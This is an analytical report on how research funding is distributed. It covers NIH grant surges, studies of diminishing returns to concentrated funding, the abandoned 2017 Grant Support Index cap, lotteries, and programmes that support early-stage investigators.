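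Established scientists from other disciplines can help a field grow quickly because they already know how to run a laboratory and bring methods that the field may lack. The NIA figures suggest that they and the other arrivals helped to fill gaps, especially in some of the smaller areas. Scientists new to the field received 70% of the grants in brain ageing, 50% in population studies and 42% in dementia care. The largest area, research on the molecular causes and physiology of the disease, received almost half of all the awards.

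However, an established immunologist who moves into Alzheimer's research doesn't add to the number of investigators in science as a whole. The surge has moved research effort from one field to another if she gives up her old subject, or enlarged an existing laboratory if she keeps her old grant and adds an Alzheimer's grant. We could find out which happened from a record of every grant each scientist held before and after the surge, but not from award totals for a single field.

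It is also unclear whether the surge increased the share of new and early-stage investigators. To tell, we would need the same percentage for years before 2015, or for similar R01s that did not benefit from the new money. Newcomers won about 23% of all NIH's R01-equivalent awards in 2003, but that figure counts awards, covers every field and is more than ten years older. The 29% may also be slightly high for the institute's Alzheimer's awards in general, since a slide presentation by Hodes gives about a quarter for the same years, though that figure may include grants other than R01s.

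More recent calls for applications suggest that the institute still wants more scientists who are new to Alzheimer's research and more who are early in their careers. In one call, NIH invited applications from scientists with expertise in their own field who had never held a major award for Alzheimer's research, and expected at least half of the awards to go to early-stage investigators. Without that condition, established scientists from other disciplines could win all the awards. In another call, which offers research experience to recent graduates, NIH still describes a shortage of Alzheimer's researchers.

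### What differed between the surges

| | NIH stimulus | NSF stimulus | Alzheimer's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Two years | Two years | About a decade so far |
| Main use of the money | Earlier applications, special calls, additions to active grants | Largely proposals already submitted | Calls on set topics, among other grants |
| Numerical target for newcomers | None overall | 2,400 | At least half early-stage in one later call |
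| Who counted as a newcomer | No NIH grant since 1985 | Never a PI or co-PI at NSF | New or early-stage under NIH's rules |
| Newcomers' share | 24% of projects from earlier applications | 35% of investigators on competitive grants | 29% of R01 recipients |

The order of the three percentages in the last row could come from the definitions alone, so it does not establish that targets and longer surges help newcomers. Park and colleagues counted a scientist who had held only a small R03 as experienced, while NIH's rules would still count her as new. Applying NIH's rules to the stimulus projects would therefore raise the 24%, perhaps above the Alzheimer's figure.

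Even with a common definition, three cases are too few to show which features of a surge bring in more newcomers. The Alzheimer's surge lasted longer than the stimulus, but it also concentrated on one disease and relied more on calls for particular topics. If it brought in more newcomers, any of these features could be the reason. NIH and NSF offer a closer comparison because they received money under the same law in the same year, but they fund different fields, and NSF combined its target with longer awards.

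Comparing the institutes within NIH could provide a better test, because they worked under the same law and general rules but used their money very differently. GAO found that the allergy and infectious diseases institute spent 69% of its stimulus money on earlier applications and 5% on new ones, while the heart, lung and blood institute spent 51% on new applications. If additions to active grants kept newcomers out, the institutes that relied on them most should have had the fewest new PIs. Researchers could check this across the 24 institutes that made grants by combining each institute's spending pattern with its recipients' funding histories, and could compare the same institutes before the stimulus.

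## Whether money at the top buys less research, and the attempt to cap it

Established scientists won most of the awards in the NIH doubling, the stimulus and the growth of Alzheimer's research. Whether science lost anything by this depends on what they did with the extra money and what others could have done with it. Several studies find that well-funded scientists produce less per dollar than moderately funded ones. This finding is fairly consistent, but it is much weaker evidence that moving the money to other scientists would have produced more research. NIH relied on such studies in May 2017 when it proposed to limit how many grants one principal investigator could hold, but dropped the plan five weeks later.

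### The return on the next dollar

The marginal return on research funding is the extra output from one more dollar, while the average return is total output divided by total funding. Returns diminish when each additional dollar adds less than the one before it, even if total output keeps rising. A laboratory that publishes five papers a year on $400,000 and seven on $800,000 has diminishing returns, because the second $400,000 added only two papers.

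There are good reasons to expect extra money to buy less research at the top. In 1985 the biologist Bruce Alberts argued that one scientist can handle only so much grant-related work. A PI who wins another grant has more people to supervise and more proposals to write, which leaves less time for research. In a very small laboratory, a little more money could raise output a lot if the PI couldn't otherwise afford a second postdoc or a vital instrument.

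Economists often describe the relationship with a Cobb-Douglas function:

Q = α × K^β

Here Q is output, K is funding, α is a scale factor, and β is roughly the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by 1%. If β is 1, doubling the money doubles the output. If β is 0.75, doubling the money raises output by 68%, and if β is 0.25, by only 19%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope β, which researchers can estimate with an ordinary regression.

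### Researchers in Québec

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, fitted this function to 12,720 university researchers in Québec. They added up each person's grants from 1998 to 2012, dividing shared grants equally among the applicants, and compared the total with the number of papers that person published from 2000 to 2013. They counted all articles and, separately, those among the 10% most cited in their specialty. The table gives their estimates of β.

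| | Articles, everyone | Articles, without outliers | Top-cited articles, everyone | Top-cited articles, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

When all researchers are included, returns diminish steeply in every field, but this result depends heavily on a few people. Leaving out 60 of the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers raises β for articles from 0.32 to 0.92, which is close to constant returns. For top-cited articles, β rises above 1, so doubling the funds is associated with more than twice as many top-cited articles.

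About a fifth of the researchers in the sample had no grants. Zero has no logarithm, so Mongeon and colleagues must have substituted a small number for the zeros. The regression therefore partly measures the difference between having no grant and having one, which tells us little about the value of a third grant.

They also found values of β below 1 when they used average citations per paper as the output, but this measure doesn't suit the method. If a laboratory gets twice the money and publishes twice as many papers of the same quality, its average citations stay the same and β is zero, although its total influence has doubled.

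The 20 best-funded health researchers had 27 times as much money as the others and published six times as many papers, which were cited 1.68 times as often as the average in their discipline. The 20 best-funded natural scientists and engineers had 40 times the money, five times the papers and a slightly lower citation rate. Expensive equipment is unlikely to explain the gap between funding and output, because a separate Canadian body pays for research infrastructure and Mongeon and colleagues excluded its grants. When they looked up the best-funded researchers, they found that most were older people with important administrative jobs, many of them deans and heads of department in the natural sciences. Such people may lend their names to applications while co-applicants do the research and publish it.

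### NIH's own analysis

Lauer et al. (2017), in *Decreasing Marginal Returns and NIH Grant Support*, did a similar analysis of more than 71,000 scientists whom NIH funded between 1996 and 2014. They measured support in points for each type of grant instead of dollars, because some kinds of research cost more than others. They agreed on the points before looking at any results, so they couldn't choose a scale that gave the answer NIH wanted.

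They measured output with the relative citation ratio, which compares a paper's citations with those of other papers in its field, allowing for its age. For each scientist they took the highest ratio, the median ratio and a yearly total. Only the yearly total measures output in the usual sense. The median has the same weakness as the Québec average, and a scientist who publishes twice as many papers can't expect the highest ratio to double.

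In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Wahls (2018) reproduced the curves from this study with dollars on the horizontal axis. The marginal return peaks at about $400,000 a year per investigator, including overheads, which is close to the median that investigators received. At $200,000 and at $800,000, an extra dollar yields 25 to 40% as much as it does at the peak. According to Wahls, the decline also appears within individual NIH institutes, among "elite" investigators, and in human and non-human research separately. Differences in cost between these broad kinds of research therefore can't be the whole explanation.

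Wahls also analyzed institutions, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018). The study used data from 2006 to 2015 for a cross-section of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year. Those with more funding produced fewer papers and citations per dollar. The comparison is hard to interpret because the largest recipients are mostly medical schools with hospitals attached, where patient studies can cost millions of dollars and yield a handful of papers.

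Most smaller studies also find that output grows more slowly than money. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) reviews earlier work on group size, most of which found that papers per member either fall or stay the same as the group grows. It also describes an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former institute director at NIH, in which the number of papers per laboratory rose until funding reached about $750,000 a year and then fell. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found no plateau among Canadian scientists, but those scientists had far smaller grants. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in their impact.

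Berg's $750,000 and Wahls's $400,000 are compatible because they measure different things. Berg looked for the funding level at which more money stops adding papers, while Wahls looked for the level at which it adds them fastest. A laboratory with $600,000 is between the two, so more money would still add papers, but more slowly than at $400,000.

### Floors, ceilings and 10,500 more investigators

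Wahls proposed that NIH give every investigator it funds at least $200,000 and no more than $800,000 a year. He calculated the effects using grants from fiscal 2015.

| | Investigators | Received in 2015 | Under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $800,000 | 5,038 | $8.39 billion | $4.03 billion |
| Less than $200,000 | 2,302 | $0.32 billion | $0.46 billion |

The ceiling would free $4.36 billion and the floor would cost $0.14 billion. The remaining $4.22 billion would pay for 10,542 more investigators at $400,000 each, an increase of about 38%. About 60,000 scientists applied over a five-year period and received no funding, so there would be no shortage of applicants.

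The arithmetic is right, but the cuts would be severe. The 5,038 investigators above the ceiling averaged $1.67 million each and would lose 52% of it. Many of them run clinical trials or projects across several institutions, which NIH would have to abandon, shrink or pay for in some other way. A reviewer of the paper also objected to including overheads in the limit. An $800,000 ceiling would leave $533,000 for the research itself at an institution that charges 50% overheads, but only $444,000 at one that charges 80%.

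The peak at $400,000 isn't the best size for a laboratory either, even if we take the curve at face value. Suppose that all scientists are equally able and that a funder has $12 million to divide equally among some of them:

| Funding per laboratory | Output per laboratory | Added by the last $200,000 | Laboratories funded | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| $400,000 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 150 |
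| $600,000 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 160 |
| $800,000 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 150 |

The marginal return is highest between $200,000 and $400,000, but the funder gets the most research for its money by giving each laboratory $600,000, where the average return is highest. Each laboratory's first $200,000 is unproductive, so on a curve of this shape the average return always peaks at a higher level of funding than the marginal return.

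The biologist Carl Bergstrom described another problem with NIH's graphs on the website Calling Bullshit in June 2017. NIH had plotted funding and output on logarithmic scales and treated the flattening curve as proof of diminishing returns. But slopes on these scales compare percentage changes, not amounts, so the curve can flatten even when returns are increasing. Suppose a laboratory's output is 1 with $100,000, 4 with $200,000 and 12 with $400,000. The curve flattens because the first doubling of funding multiplies output by four and the second by three. But the second $100,000 adds 3 units of output, while the next $200,000 adds 8, an average of 4 for each $100,000.

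Bergstrom left open the possibility that returns eventually diminish. He mentions a replotting of NIH's data on ordinary scales, which he had not checked, in which the curve steepens and then flattens. His point matters for Wahls's proposal because the graph behind the proposal comes from the same NIH team and also has logarithmic axes. If that curve also shows percentage changes, output per dollar may still be rising well beyond $400,000.

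### Comparing different people

All of these studies compare scientists who have a lot of money with others who have less. A funder that wants to move money needs to know how the same scientist's output would change with more or less funding. In Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, Bergstrom argues that NIH confused these two comparisons, and that this is the more serious mistake.

An example with three scientists can show why. Each has constant returns, so extra money never becomes less useful to any of them, but they differ in ability, and the funder gives more to the better ones.

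| | Funding | Papers per $100,000 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $200,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | $400,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Carla | $800,000 | 3 | 24 |

Moving $100,000 from Carla to Ann would mean a net loss of two papers, because Carla would write three fewer and Ann only one more. Someone who saw only their funding and paper counts would conclude that returns diminish and expect the transfer to gain half a paper, since each additional $100,000 goes with four more papers between Ann and Ben but 3.5 between Ben and Carla.

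The argument assumes that review panels give more money to people who use it better. Bergstrom thinks this must be true to some extent if the panels are useful. But panels may also respond to reputation, and the Dutch threshold study found that winning an early grant led to more funding later without a visible rise in productivity. If large portfolios come partly from luck or seniority, moving money away from them would sacrifice less research than the example suggests.

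Funders also tend to give more money to able scientists, who would have published more anyway, so money looks more productive than it is. In the example, the comparison overstates what Ann and Ben could do with extra money. It could also hide how little a well-funded laboratory gains from its last grant. So we can't tell from these curves whether a transfer would raise or lower total output.

### What one more NIH grant adds

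A better method is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) did this with NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Its R01 sample contained 54,742 applications from 18,135 researchers. Jacob and Lefgren matched applicants to publications by name and kept only those with uncommon surnames, to avoid crediting one scientist with another's papers. NIH staff sometimes funded applications out of order, so Jacob and Lefgren used the jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff to estimate a grant's effect.

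The average R01 in the sample was worth $1.7 million and led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of about 7%. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in that time. A simple regression that adjusted for review scores and past productivity gave nearly the same result as the less precise comparison at the cutoff.

This casts doubt on a figure Wahls uses to support his case. He reports that an investigator's first R01 yields about five publications and a third R01 only about one more. Scientists with one grant may well publish about five papers, but the grant didn't necessarily add all five, because some scientists would have written many of the same papers without it.

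Jacob and Lefgren suggest that rejected applicants often found money elsewhere. Rejected applicants' papers were just as likely as winners' papers to acknowledge at least one funder, and papers in the sample listed 2.45 funding sources on average. Some applicants also revised their proposals and won later. Dividing $1.7 million by one paper would greatly exaggerate the cost of a publication, because it leaves out the unknown amount that rejected applicants spent on their research.

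The result suggests that a well-funded PI who loses one grant would publish nearly as much as before, which favours a cap, but also that the applicant just below the funding cutoff, who would receive the money, would gain little. It therefore supports neither side of the argument over concentration. Whether a transfer helps depends on which of the two is less able to replace a lost grant. Scientists with several grants can usually rely on the others, while a beginner with no other support may have to close the laboratory.

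Jacob and Lefgren's results for postdoctoral fellowships are consistent with this. An NIH fellowship, which is often a young researcher's main or only funding, raised publications by about 20% over five years. Fellowships also cost far less than R01s. But postdocs differ from independent investigators in many other ways, so this is only a hint that money does more for people who have no alternative funding.

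### What papers leave out, and the case for large laboratories

Papers and citations measure only part of what a grant pays for. Mongeon and colleagues point out that some well-funded scientists are mainly educators or organisers of research networks, whose contribution appears in other people's publications. Their data also leave out patents and the number of students each laboratory trained. A clinical trial that shows a common treatment to be useless can save many lives but produce only one paper.

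Large grants may also support facilities that several laboratories use. If the other laboratories' papers don't credit the grant, its output per dollar looks lower than it is.

The best argument for concentrating funding is that some scientists are much more productive than others and would make better use of additional money. If so, equal funding would waste their ability. Some projects also can't be divided; for example, ten laboratories that each had a tenth of a trial's budget could not run the trial. And a funder may care more about a few major discoveries than about the number of papers. The Québec estimate of 1.22 for top-cited articles in the natural sciences is at least consistent with that view, though it depends on which outliers the researchers removed.

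Yet a funder that wants major discoveries may do better to spread its money across more ideas, because nobody knows in advance where those discoveries will come from. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), which covers life science and medicine, reports that scientists with larger grants each opened up more new research topics, but that the smallest grants produced more new topics for the money spent. This study also compares different scientists, so Bergstrom's objection applies. He nevertheless thought diversity of research was a reasonable argument for a cap, and that NIH should have used it instead of claiming to know which distribution of funding maximised citations.

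### How the Grant Support Index worked

NIH built its points scheme before deciding to use it for policy. Its deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, presented a plan for a Grant Support Index on 27 April 2017, according to a summary by NIH (2017). The director, Francis Collins, announced the plan publicly on 2 May.

An R01 with a single PI counted for 7 points. Smaller grants such as the R03 and R21 counted for less, and large ones such as the P01, which funds several linked projects, counted for more. The ceiling was 21 points, the equivalent of three R01s. A PI whose new application would take her past 21 points had to explain in it how she would reduce her other grants if she won, but the plan did not force anyone to give up a grant immediately.

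Suppose a PI has two R01s, worth 14 points in total, and applies for a P01. *Gender Disparity in National Institutes of Health Funding Among Surgeon-Scientists* describes the index as a scale from 1 to 10 for each grant, so a P01 would add more than 7 points and at most 10. Her total would exceed the 21-point ceiling and could reach 24. She might give up one R01 to accept the P01, which would bring her down to between 14 and 17 points. She could then add a small exploratory grant, but nothing close to another R01 unless the P01 counted for barely more than an R01. If she had applied for an R21 instead of the P01, she would have stayed below the ceiling and kept both R01s.

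The index scored grants by type, regardless of their dollar value. A PI with four modest R01s would have exceeded the cap, while one with a single very expensive project would have been far below it. Wahls calculated that only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year held more than three R01 equivalents, so the cap would not have affected most of the best-funded scientists.

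NIH (2017) expected the cap to affect about 6% of investigators and to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards. The 6% is plausible. According to Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures, 3.9% of PIs had four or more research project grants in 2020, and some with three would have exceeded the 21-point limit because one of their grants was large.

The American Thoracic Society's *NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap* (2017) puts the money involved at $250 million, which is hard to reconcile with 1,600 awards because it comes to only about $156,000 each. An average research project grant cost about $500,000 a year in 2020, so $250 million would support about 500 of them at a time. The dollar amount and the number of awards may cover different periods.

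Wahls dismissed 1,600 awards as trivial beside the nearly 50,000 grants that NIH was supporting, but 1,600 is almost as many as the 1,720 R01-equivalent awards that newcomers won in all of 2003. However, NIH meant the money for mid-career as well as early-career researchers. Many mid-career researchers already had grants or had held them before, so the cap would have moved some money from one group of established investigators to another.

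### Objections, and the end of the plan

According to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB), scientists argued for the next few weeks about which grants should count and for how many points. If running a training programme used up points, a scientist near the cap would have a reason to leave it to someone else. The same applied to joint projects. A PI with three R01s might refuse to lead part of a clinical network, even if she was the best person for it, because she would have to give up a grant for her own laboratory.

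FABBS's *NIH Scraps Grant Support Index, Announces Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017) lists such objections from NIH's advisory councils. Critics feared that the cap would discourage team science, complex trials and research networks, and weaken support for infrastructure and training. They also had "significant concerns" about the method NIH used to assess research impact. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung researchers and doctors, worried about the effect on peer review, presumably because a cap could block a proposal that a review panel had judged to be among the best.

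These objections are stronger against how NIH assigned points than against a limit itself. NIH could have left training grants out of the index, or divided the points for a joint project among its leaders. But with exceptions, the cap would have freed less money, and universities would have had a reason to relabel grants or name a junior colleague as PI.

Supporters thought the plan was, if anything, too weak. An article on the ASCB website defended it, arguing that large laboratories produced less per dollar and that the existing system wasted people by training many more scientists than it could employ. NIH based its case partly on the citation curves, but it also argued that because discoveries are unpredictable, it should support more researchers on a wider range of problems.

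On 8 June 2017, Collins announced that NIH would not go ahead with the cap for the time being. NIH instead started the Next Generation Researchers Initiative, which set money aside for early- and mid-career scientists without limiting anyone else.

People disagreed about why NIH dropped the cap. FABBS's account stresses the advisory councils' concerns about the index. Wahls quotes the biologist Mark Peifer, who blamed "a few very well-funded and powerful scientists" and the silence of everybody else. The two explanations are compatible, because the people with the most to lose also had good technical arguments. The potential winners were hard to organise because none of them knew whether they would get one of the new awards, whereas about 6% of investigators knew they might lose a grant. Grant's *Researchers Petition to Bring Back Grant Caps* reports that more than 950 researchers signed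 a petition for the cap, but only after NIH had dropped it.

### Limits that NIH did adopt

NIH has milder rules for PIs who already have a lot of money. By 2012 it was giving extra review to applicants with more than $1 million in grants, as its National Institute of General Medical Sciences had done for more than 20 years. Reviewers consider whether the laboratory needs another grant, but they can still decide that it does. The extra review should mostly hurt well-funded PIs whose new project overlaps with an old one. It doesn't seem to have stopped PIs from accumulating grants, since the proportion with three or more rose again from 2015.

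The general medical sciences institute also has a grant called MIRA, which supports a scientist's whole research programme instead of one project. In return, the holder can receive no other research funding from that institute. The grant suits scientists who want stable funding and fewer applications. It only partly limits how much funding one scientist can accumulate, because the holder can still win grants from other NIH institutes.

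In July 2025, NIH announced that it would accept at most six applications from any PI per calendar year. The rule doesn't cap how much funding a PI can hold. At the fiscal 2024 success rate of 18.5%, a PI who applied six times every year would win about 1.1 awards a year. If each lasted four years, she would have four or five grants at any time, well above the ceiling that NIH abandoned in 2017. The rule might still help newcomers a little if it reduces competing applications from large laboratories. It could hurt scientists who depend on grants for their salaries and have to apply often.

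Since January 2026, institute directors have been free to weigh a PI's existing funding when awarding grants. This comes closer to a cap but sets no numerical limit. An institute could use this freedom to pass over a PI with four grants in favour of a beginner, or hardly use it at all. The first grants made this way are less than a year old, so any effect on research output will take several years to see.

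NIH said that paying for grants up front was one reason competing awards fell in fiscal 2025. An institute with $100 million for new four-year grants that cost $500,000 a year, for example, can start 200 of them if it pays for one year at a time. If it spends half of the money on grants paid in full, it can start only 125: 25 at $2 million each and 100 paid yearly. The shortage is temporary, because the following year the institute owes $50 million less on these grants than it would have otherwise and can use that money to start more.

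The transition harms people who need a new grant now, especially those with no other. An established PI in the middle of a five-year grant still receives her yearly payment and can apply again when conditions improve, but a newcomer who doesn't get a grant may lose a faculty job before then. A fully paid grant is safer for those who win one, because a later budget cut can't reduce it as easily.

NIH aims to spread money more evenly across the states, which now receive very different amounts. An earlier paper by Wahls, *Biases in grant proposal success rates, funding rates and award sizes*, reports that research project funding from 2004 to 2013 averaged $283 a year per resident in Massachusetts, $54 nationally and $2.36 in Idaho. Applicants in poorly funded states stand to gain at the expense of those in Boston, whatever their career stage, so a beginner at a leading Massachusetts hospital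 could lose to a well-established professor in Nebraska. The policy would therefore make funding more even between places without necessarily bringing in new people.

### Drawing lots

Some reformers propose a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest, sometimes after funding the best outright. Suppose 100 proposals pass review, 60 from established scientists and 40 from newcomers, and the funder can afford 30. If the established scientists have somewhat better scores, ranking the proposals might give them 22 grants and newcomers eight. Drawing all 30 by lottery would give newcomers 12 on average.

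Reviewers who screen proposals before a lottery could still favor familiar names at that stage. A lottery also doesn't stop laboratories from accumulating grants, because a laboratory that enters three good proposals has three chances, and past winners apply more often than past losers. To prevent this, a funder would have to combine the lottery with a limit on applications or grants.

There is little experimental evidence on who wins under rules like these. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, collected reports on 50 changes that funders and others had made, and noted a lack of large experiments. One related change hid applicants' names and records from reviewers and let each reviewer pick one proposal to fund. Reviewers then supported ideas that would otherwise have failed, and early-career researchers felt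 freer to propose unusual projects. These results are encouraging for newcomers, but they don't show how many more of them won funding.

Lotteries would also help to show how much an additional grant adds to the output of a large laboratory and of a small one, which NIH's curves could not. If chance decides which of several equally promising scientists gets a second or third grant, ability no longer explains the difference in what they publish afterwards. A funder could then measure the grant's effect directly by recording the results for both winners and losers, including any money the losers found elsewhere.

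## Programmes that reserve money for new investigators

The initiative that replaced NIH's proposed grant cap in 2017 was the latest of many attempts to help newcomers directly. Since 1977 NIH has offered them special grants, easier funding cutoffs and longer awards. The first special grants achieved little. Later rules probably brought in more first-time investigators, although their effect is hard to separate from the effect of a growing budget. Many of the people they helped never won a second grant.

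### The R23 and the R29

In 1977 NIH introduced the New Investigator Research Award, or R23. In 1986 it replaced the R23 with the R29, which was smaller than an ordinary R01. It stopped offering the R29 in 1998. NIH later said it ended both grants because neither did much to help newcomers get independent funding.

The National Academies' *Establishing Stable Research Programs*, a chapter of the 2005 report *Bridges to Independence*, adds that the special R29 grants did not lead more newcomers to apply. Part of the problem was that university promotion committees gave credit only for an R01. A beginner who accepted an R29 had less money than an R01 holder and might still need an R01 to get tenure.

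Newcomers' share of R01-equivalent awards fell sharply while NIH was offering these grants. The grants didn't reverse the decline, though the share might have fallen further without them.

### A box on the form and a higher payline

After the R29 ended, newcomers applied for ordinary R01s and ticked a box to identify themselves as new. NIH told reviewers to judge these applications more on the proposed approach than on the applicant's record, and to expect less preliminary data. The National Academies doubted that panels followed this advice consistently, since newcomers still received worse scores. The Academies proposed a special R01 of normal size that would last five years and have its own budget, so that newcomers would compete only with one another. Applicants would describe their previous experience instead of preliminary results, and panels would score every application.

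Some institutes helped newcomers after the review instead. Since 1998, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) has given them special consideration and five-year grants rather than the usual four-year ones. According to NIGMS, about 45% of newcomers who applied between 2001 and 2003 won an R01 within three years of their first application. NIGMS funded newcomers' first applications more often than established investigators' new projects, although panels had given the newcomers worse scores. When the first group of newcomers came up for renewal in 2003, they did about as well as established investigators.

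This account comes from the institute itself and covers only one group's renewals, at the end of the doubling. Newcomers remained at 6 to 7% of the investigators the institute supported each year, enough to replace those who left. The policy may have prevented a decline in their share, but it did not increase it.

The heart, lung and blood institute set a higher payline for newcomers. According to NHLBI's *Fostering the Independence of New Investigators* (2006), it funded most applicants to the 14th percentile and newcomers with new projects to the 19th. If newcomers' applications are spread evenly across the percentiles, the higher payline funds 36% more of them. The institute also stopped shortening newcomers' grants to save money. Newcomers who narrowly missed the payline could answer the reviewers' criticisms in a letter to the staff, rather than waiting six months for another full review.

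### From postdoc to first laboratory

NIH's K awards give scientists time to develop their research, often under a mentor, before they run their own laboratories. In 2006 only about 20% of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's K holders went on to win a research project grant. The K99/R00 award addresses one weak point, the move from a postdoctoral position to a first faculty job. It pays for mentored research, then for independent work if the scientist finds a suitable post.

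*From improvised to intentional* (Williams, Gallagher and colleagues), an account of a 2025 workshop on physician-scientists, reports that about 60% of the National Cancer Institute's K99/R00 holders won an R01. The figure was 50% for scientists who received K awards from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 2010 and 2015. Many of these scientists would probably have succeeded anyway, because they had already won a competition. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* (Garrison and Ley, 2022) cites a fairer comparison, which matched holders of mentored K awards with similar applicants who had been turned down. The award raised the likelihood of a later independent NIH grant by 24%.

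Such awards can also add to the competition for R01s by preparing more scientists to apply for them. The number of individual K awards from NIH rose from 2,312 in 1998 to 4,334 in 2007, but only 4% more people won R01-equivalent grants in 2005 than in 1998.

### The ten-year limit

In 2009 NIH began to favour early-stage investigators, those within ten years of finishing their training, over other newcomers. NINDS's *FY21 Funding Outcomes Data* describes the NIH policy of giving early-stage investigators the same success rate as established investigators who propose new projects. For example, if an institute funds 20% of new projects from established investigators, it goes down the early-stage ranking until it has funded 20% of those projects too.

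NIH hoped that the rule would encourage scientists to apply earlier. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, found that the median time from PhD to first R01 at that institute rose from six years in 1990 to 12 in 2016. They think the rule stopped a further increase, but in their data the time began to level off in 2005, four years before the rule. About two-thirds of the increase seems to have been in the time before scientists first applied, which easier review could not directly shorten.

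As careers started later, the ten-year limit excluded more people. Of the PhDs who won a first R01 from the cancer institute between 1996 and 2002, 65% did so within ten years of their degree, compared with 46% between 2010 and 2016. Antman and colleagues suggest raising the limit to 12 or 13 years, because a scientist who spends five years on a K award may otherwise lose the advantage just when she is ready to apply.

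### The 2017 initiative and the growing budget

The Next Generation Researchers Initiative followed the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which required NIH to create more opportunities for new researchers. The table combines Garrison and Ley's figures for the first three years with later figures from NIH.

| | First-time R01-equivalent recipients | Early-stage investigators who won one |
|---|---|---|
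| 2010 | 1,877 | – |
| 2015 | 1,523 | – |
| 2020 | 2,243 | – |
| 2021 | 2,477 | 1,513 |
| 2022 | 2,526 | 1,609 |
| 2023 | 2,465 | 1,587 |
| 2024 | 2,254 | 1,423 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 1,144 |

The first column includes newcomers of any career length. It probably leaves out people who didn't tell NIH their age, at least from 2021. In a separate count by career stage, NIH (2026) gives 2,801 newcomers with new R01-equivalent grants in 2023. Of these, 2,518 had reported an age, which is close to the 2,465 in the table. The full numbers since 2021 may therefore be 10 to 14% higher.

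The NIH budget grew by about 37% between 2015 and 2020, from $30.3 billion to $41.4 billion, so the number of first-time recipients would probably have risen even without any initiative. But the number of first-time recipients rose by 47%. During the doubling, the budget grew by more than 90% and the number of first-time recipients by only 16%. Budget growth alone does not explain this difference.

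But the contrast exaggerates the effect of policy, because 2015 came after years of tight budgets. The number of first-time recipients in 2020 was only 20% higher than in 2010. NIH has also widened its definition of an R01 equivalent. If the older counts left out cooperative agreements and several smaller categories that NIH now includes, up to 228 of the 2,477 recipients in 2021 were counted only because of the new definition. Since 2006, NIH has recognised several PIs on one grant, so the number of recipients can grow faster than the number of grants.

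The budget began growing in fiscal 2016 and the initiative started in the middle of fiscal 2017. Yearly counts for the period in between would help to separate the two causes, but Garrison and Ley had none. The best evidence that the initiative had an effect of its own comes from the cancer institute, which increased its awards to early-stage investigators by more than 25% between 2017 and 2018, while the NIH budget was growing by less than 10% a year.

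### A first grant without a second

A newcomer who wins an R01 usually applies for the next grant within five years, and that application competes with everyone else's. If a funder helps more people win a first grant but has no more money for second ones, some of them will still leave, only later.

If a funder raises its yearly intake from 100 newcomers to 130, but the proportion who still have a grant six years later falls from 40% to 30%, the number who stay falls from 40 to 39. The extra newcomers do useful research in the meantime, but the field gains no lasting laboratories, and those who leave are several years older and may find it harder to start another career.

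In *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Haggerty and Fenton (2018) followed 1,496 scientists who received their first major grant from NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57% had won another. The rest stopped competing after five years on average, about when their first grant would have ended. Around 12% of the whole group never applied again.

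Retention at the cancer institute has fallen. Among scientists who won their first R01 in 1992, 1997 or 2002, 40 to 42% held an R01 from the institute six years later. The figure was 26% for those who started in 2007 and 34% for those who started in 2011. The 2002 group entered during the NIH doubling and needed new funding after it ended, yet did almost as well as the earlier groups. Of the 2011 group, another 7% held an R01 only from a different institute, 45% had applied without success, and 14% had not applied.

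Preferences for newcomers may also bring in people who are less likely to stay funded. From 2006 the allergy institute had a special payline for newcomers, and it also funded some whose scores missed that line. Of those who missed it, 48% later won another grant, compared with 60% of those who met it. Haggerty and Fenton suggest that the first group may have struggled once they had to meet the ordinary payline. Still, nearly half of them won another grant, so the preference often did more than delay their loss of funding.

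### Longer and more flexible grants

To help newcomers stay funded, the National Cancer Institute began in 2018 to convert the R01 grants of its best-scoring early-stage investigators into R37s, which can last seven years instead of five. Antman and colleagues expected the longer term to give investigators time to win a grant for a second project before they had to renew the first. That would suit the way the institute's investigators tend to stay funded. Of those in the 2011 group who still had R01 funding in 2017, 75% held a new grant rather than a renewal.

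According to Williams and colleagues, the R37 raised the rate at which holders won a second R01 by nearly 40%, from an implied rate of about 25% to almost 35% by the fourth year. However, the two extra years of funding begin only after the fifth year, so holders had not yet received that money when the researchers measured the effect. Knowing that it was coming may have freed them to write a new proposal.

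Selection may be a better explanation. The institute gives R37s to early-stage investigators whose scores fall within the payline for established investigators. Haggerty and Fenton found that scientists with better scores on their first grant were more likely to win another. A fair test would compare R37 holders with earlier newcomers who had equally good scores but received ordinary R01s.

The other grant, the R35 or MIRA, funds a whole research programme. At the general medical sciences institute, it runs for five years instead of four. Williams and colleagues report that it lowered the age at first independent award by one or two years and that nearly 80% of holders renew. It has become the institute's main grant for early-stage investigators, going to 234 of the 293 it funded in fiscal 2021 (NIGMS, 2022).

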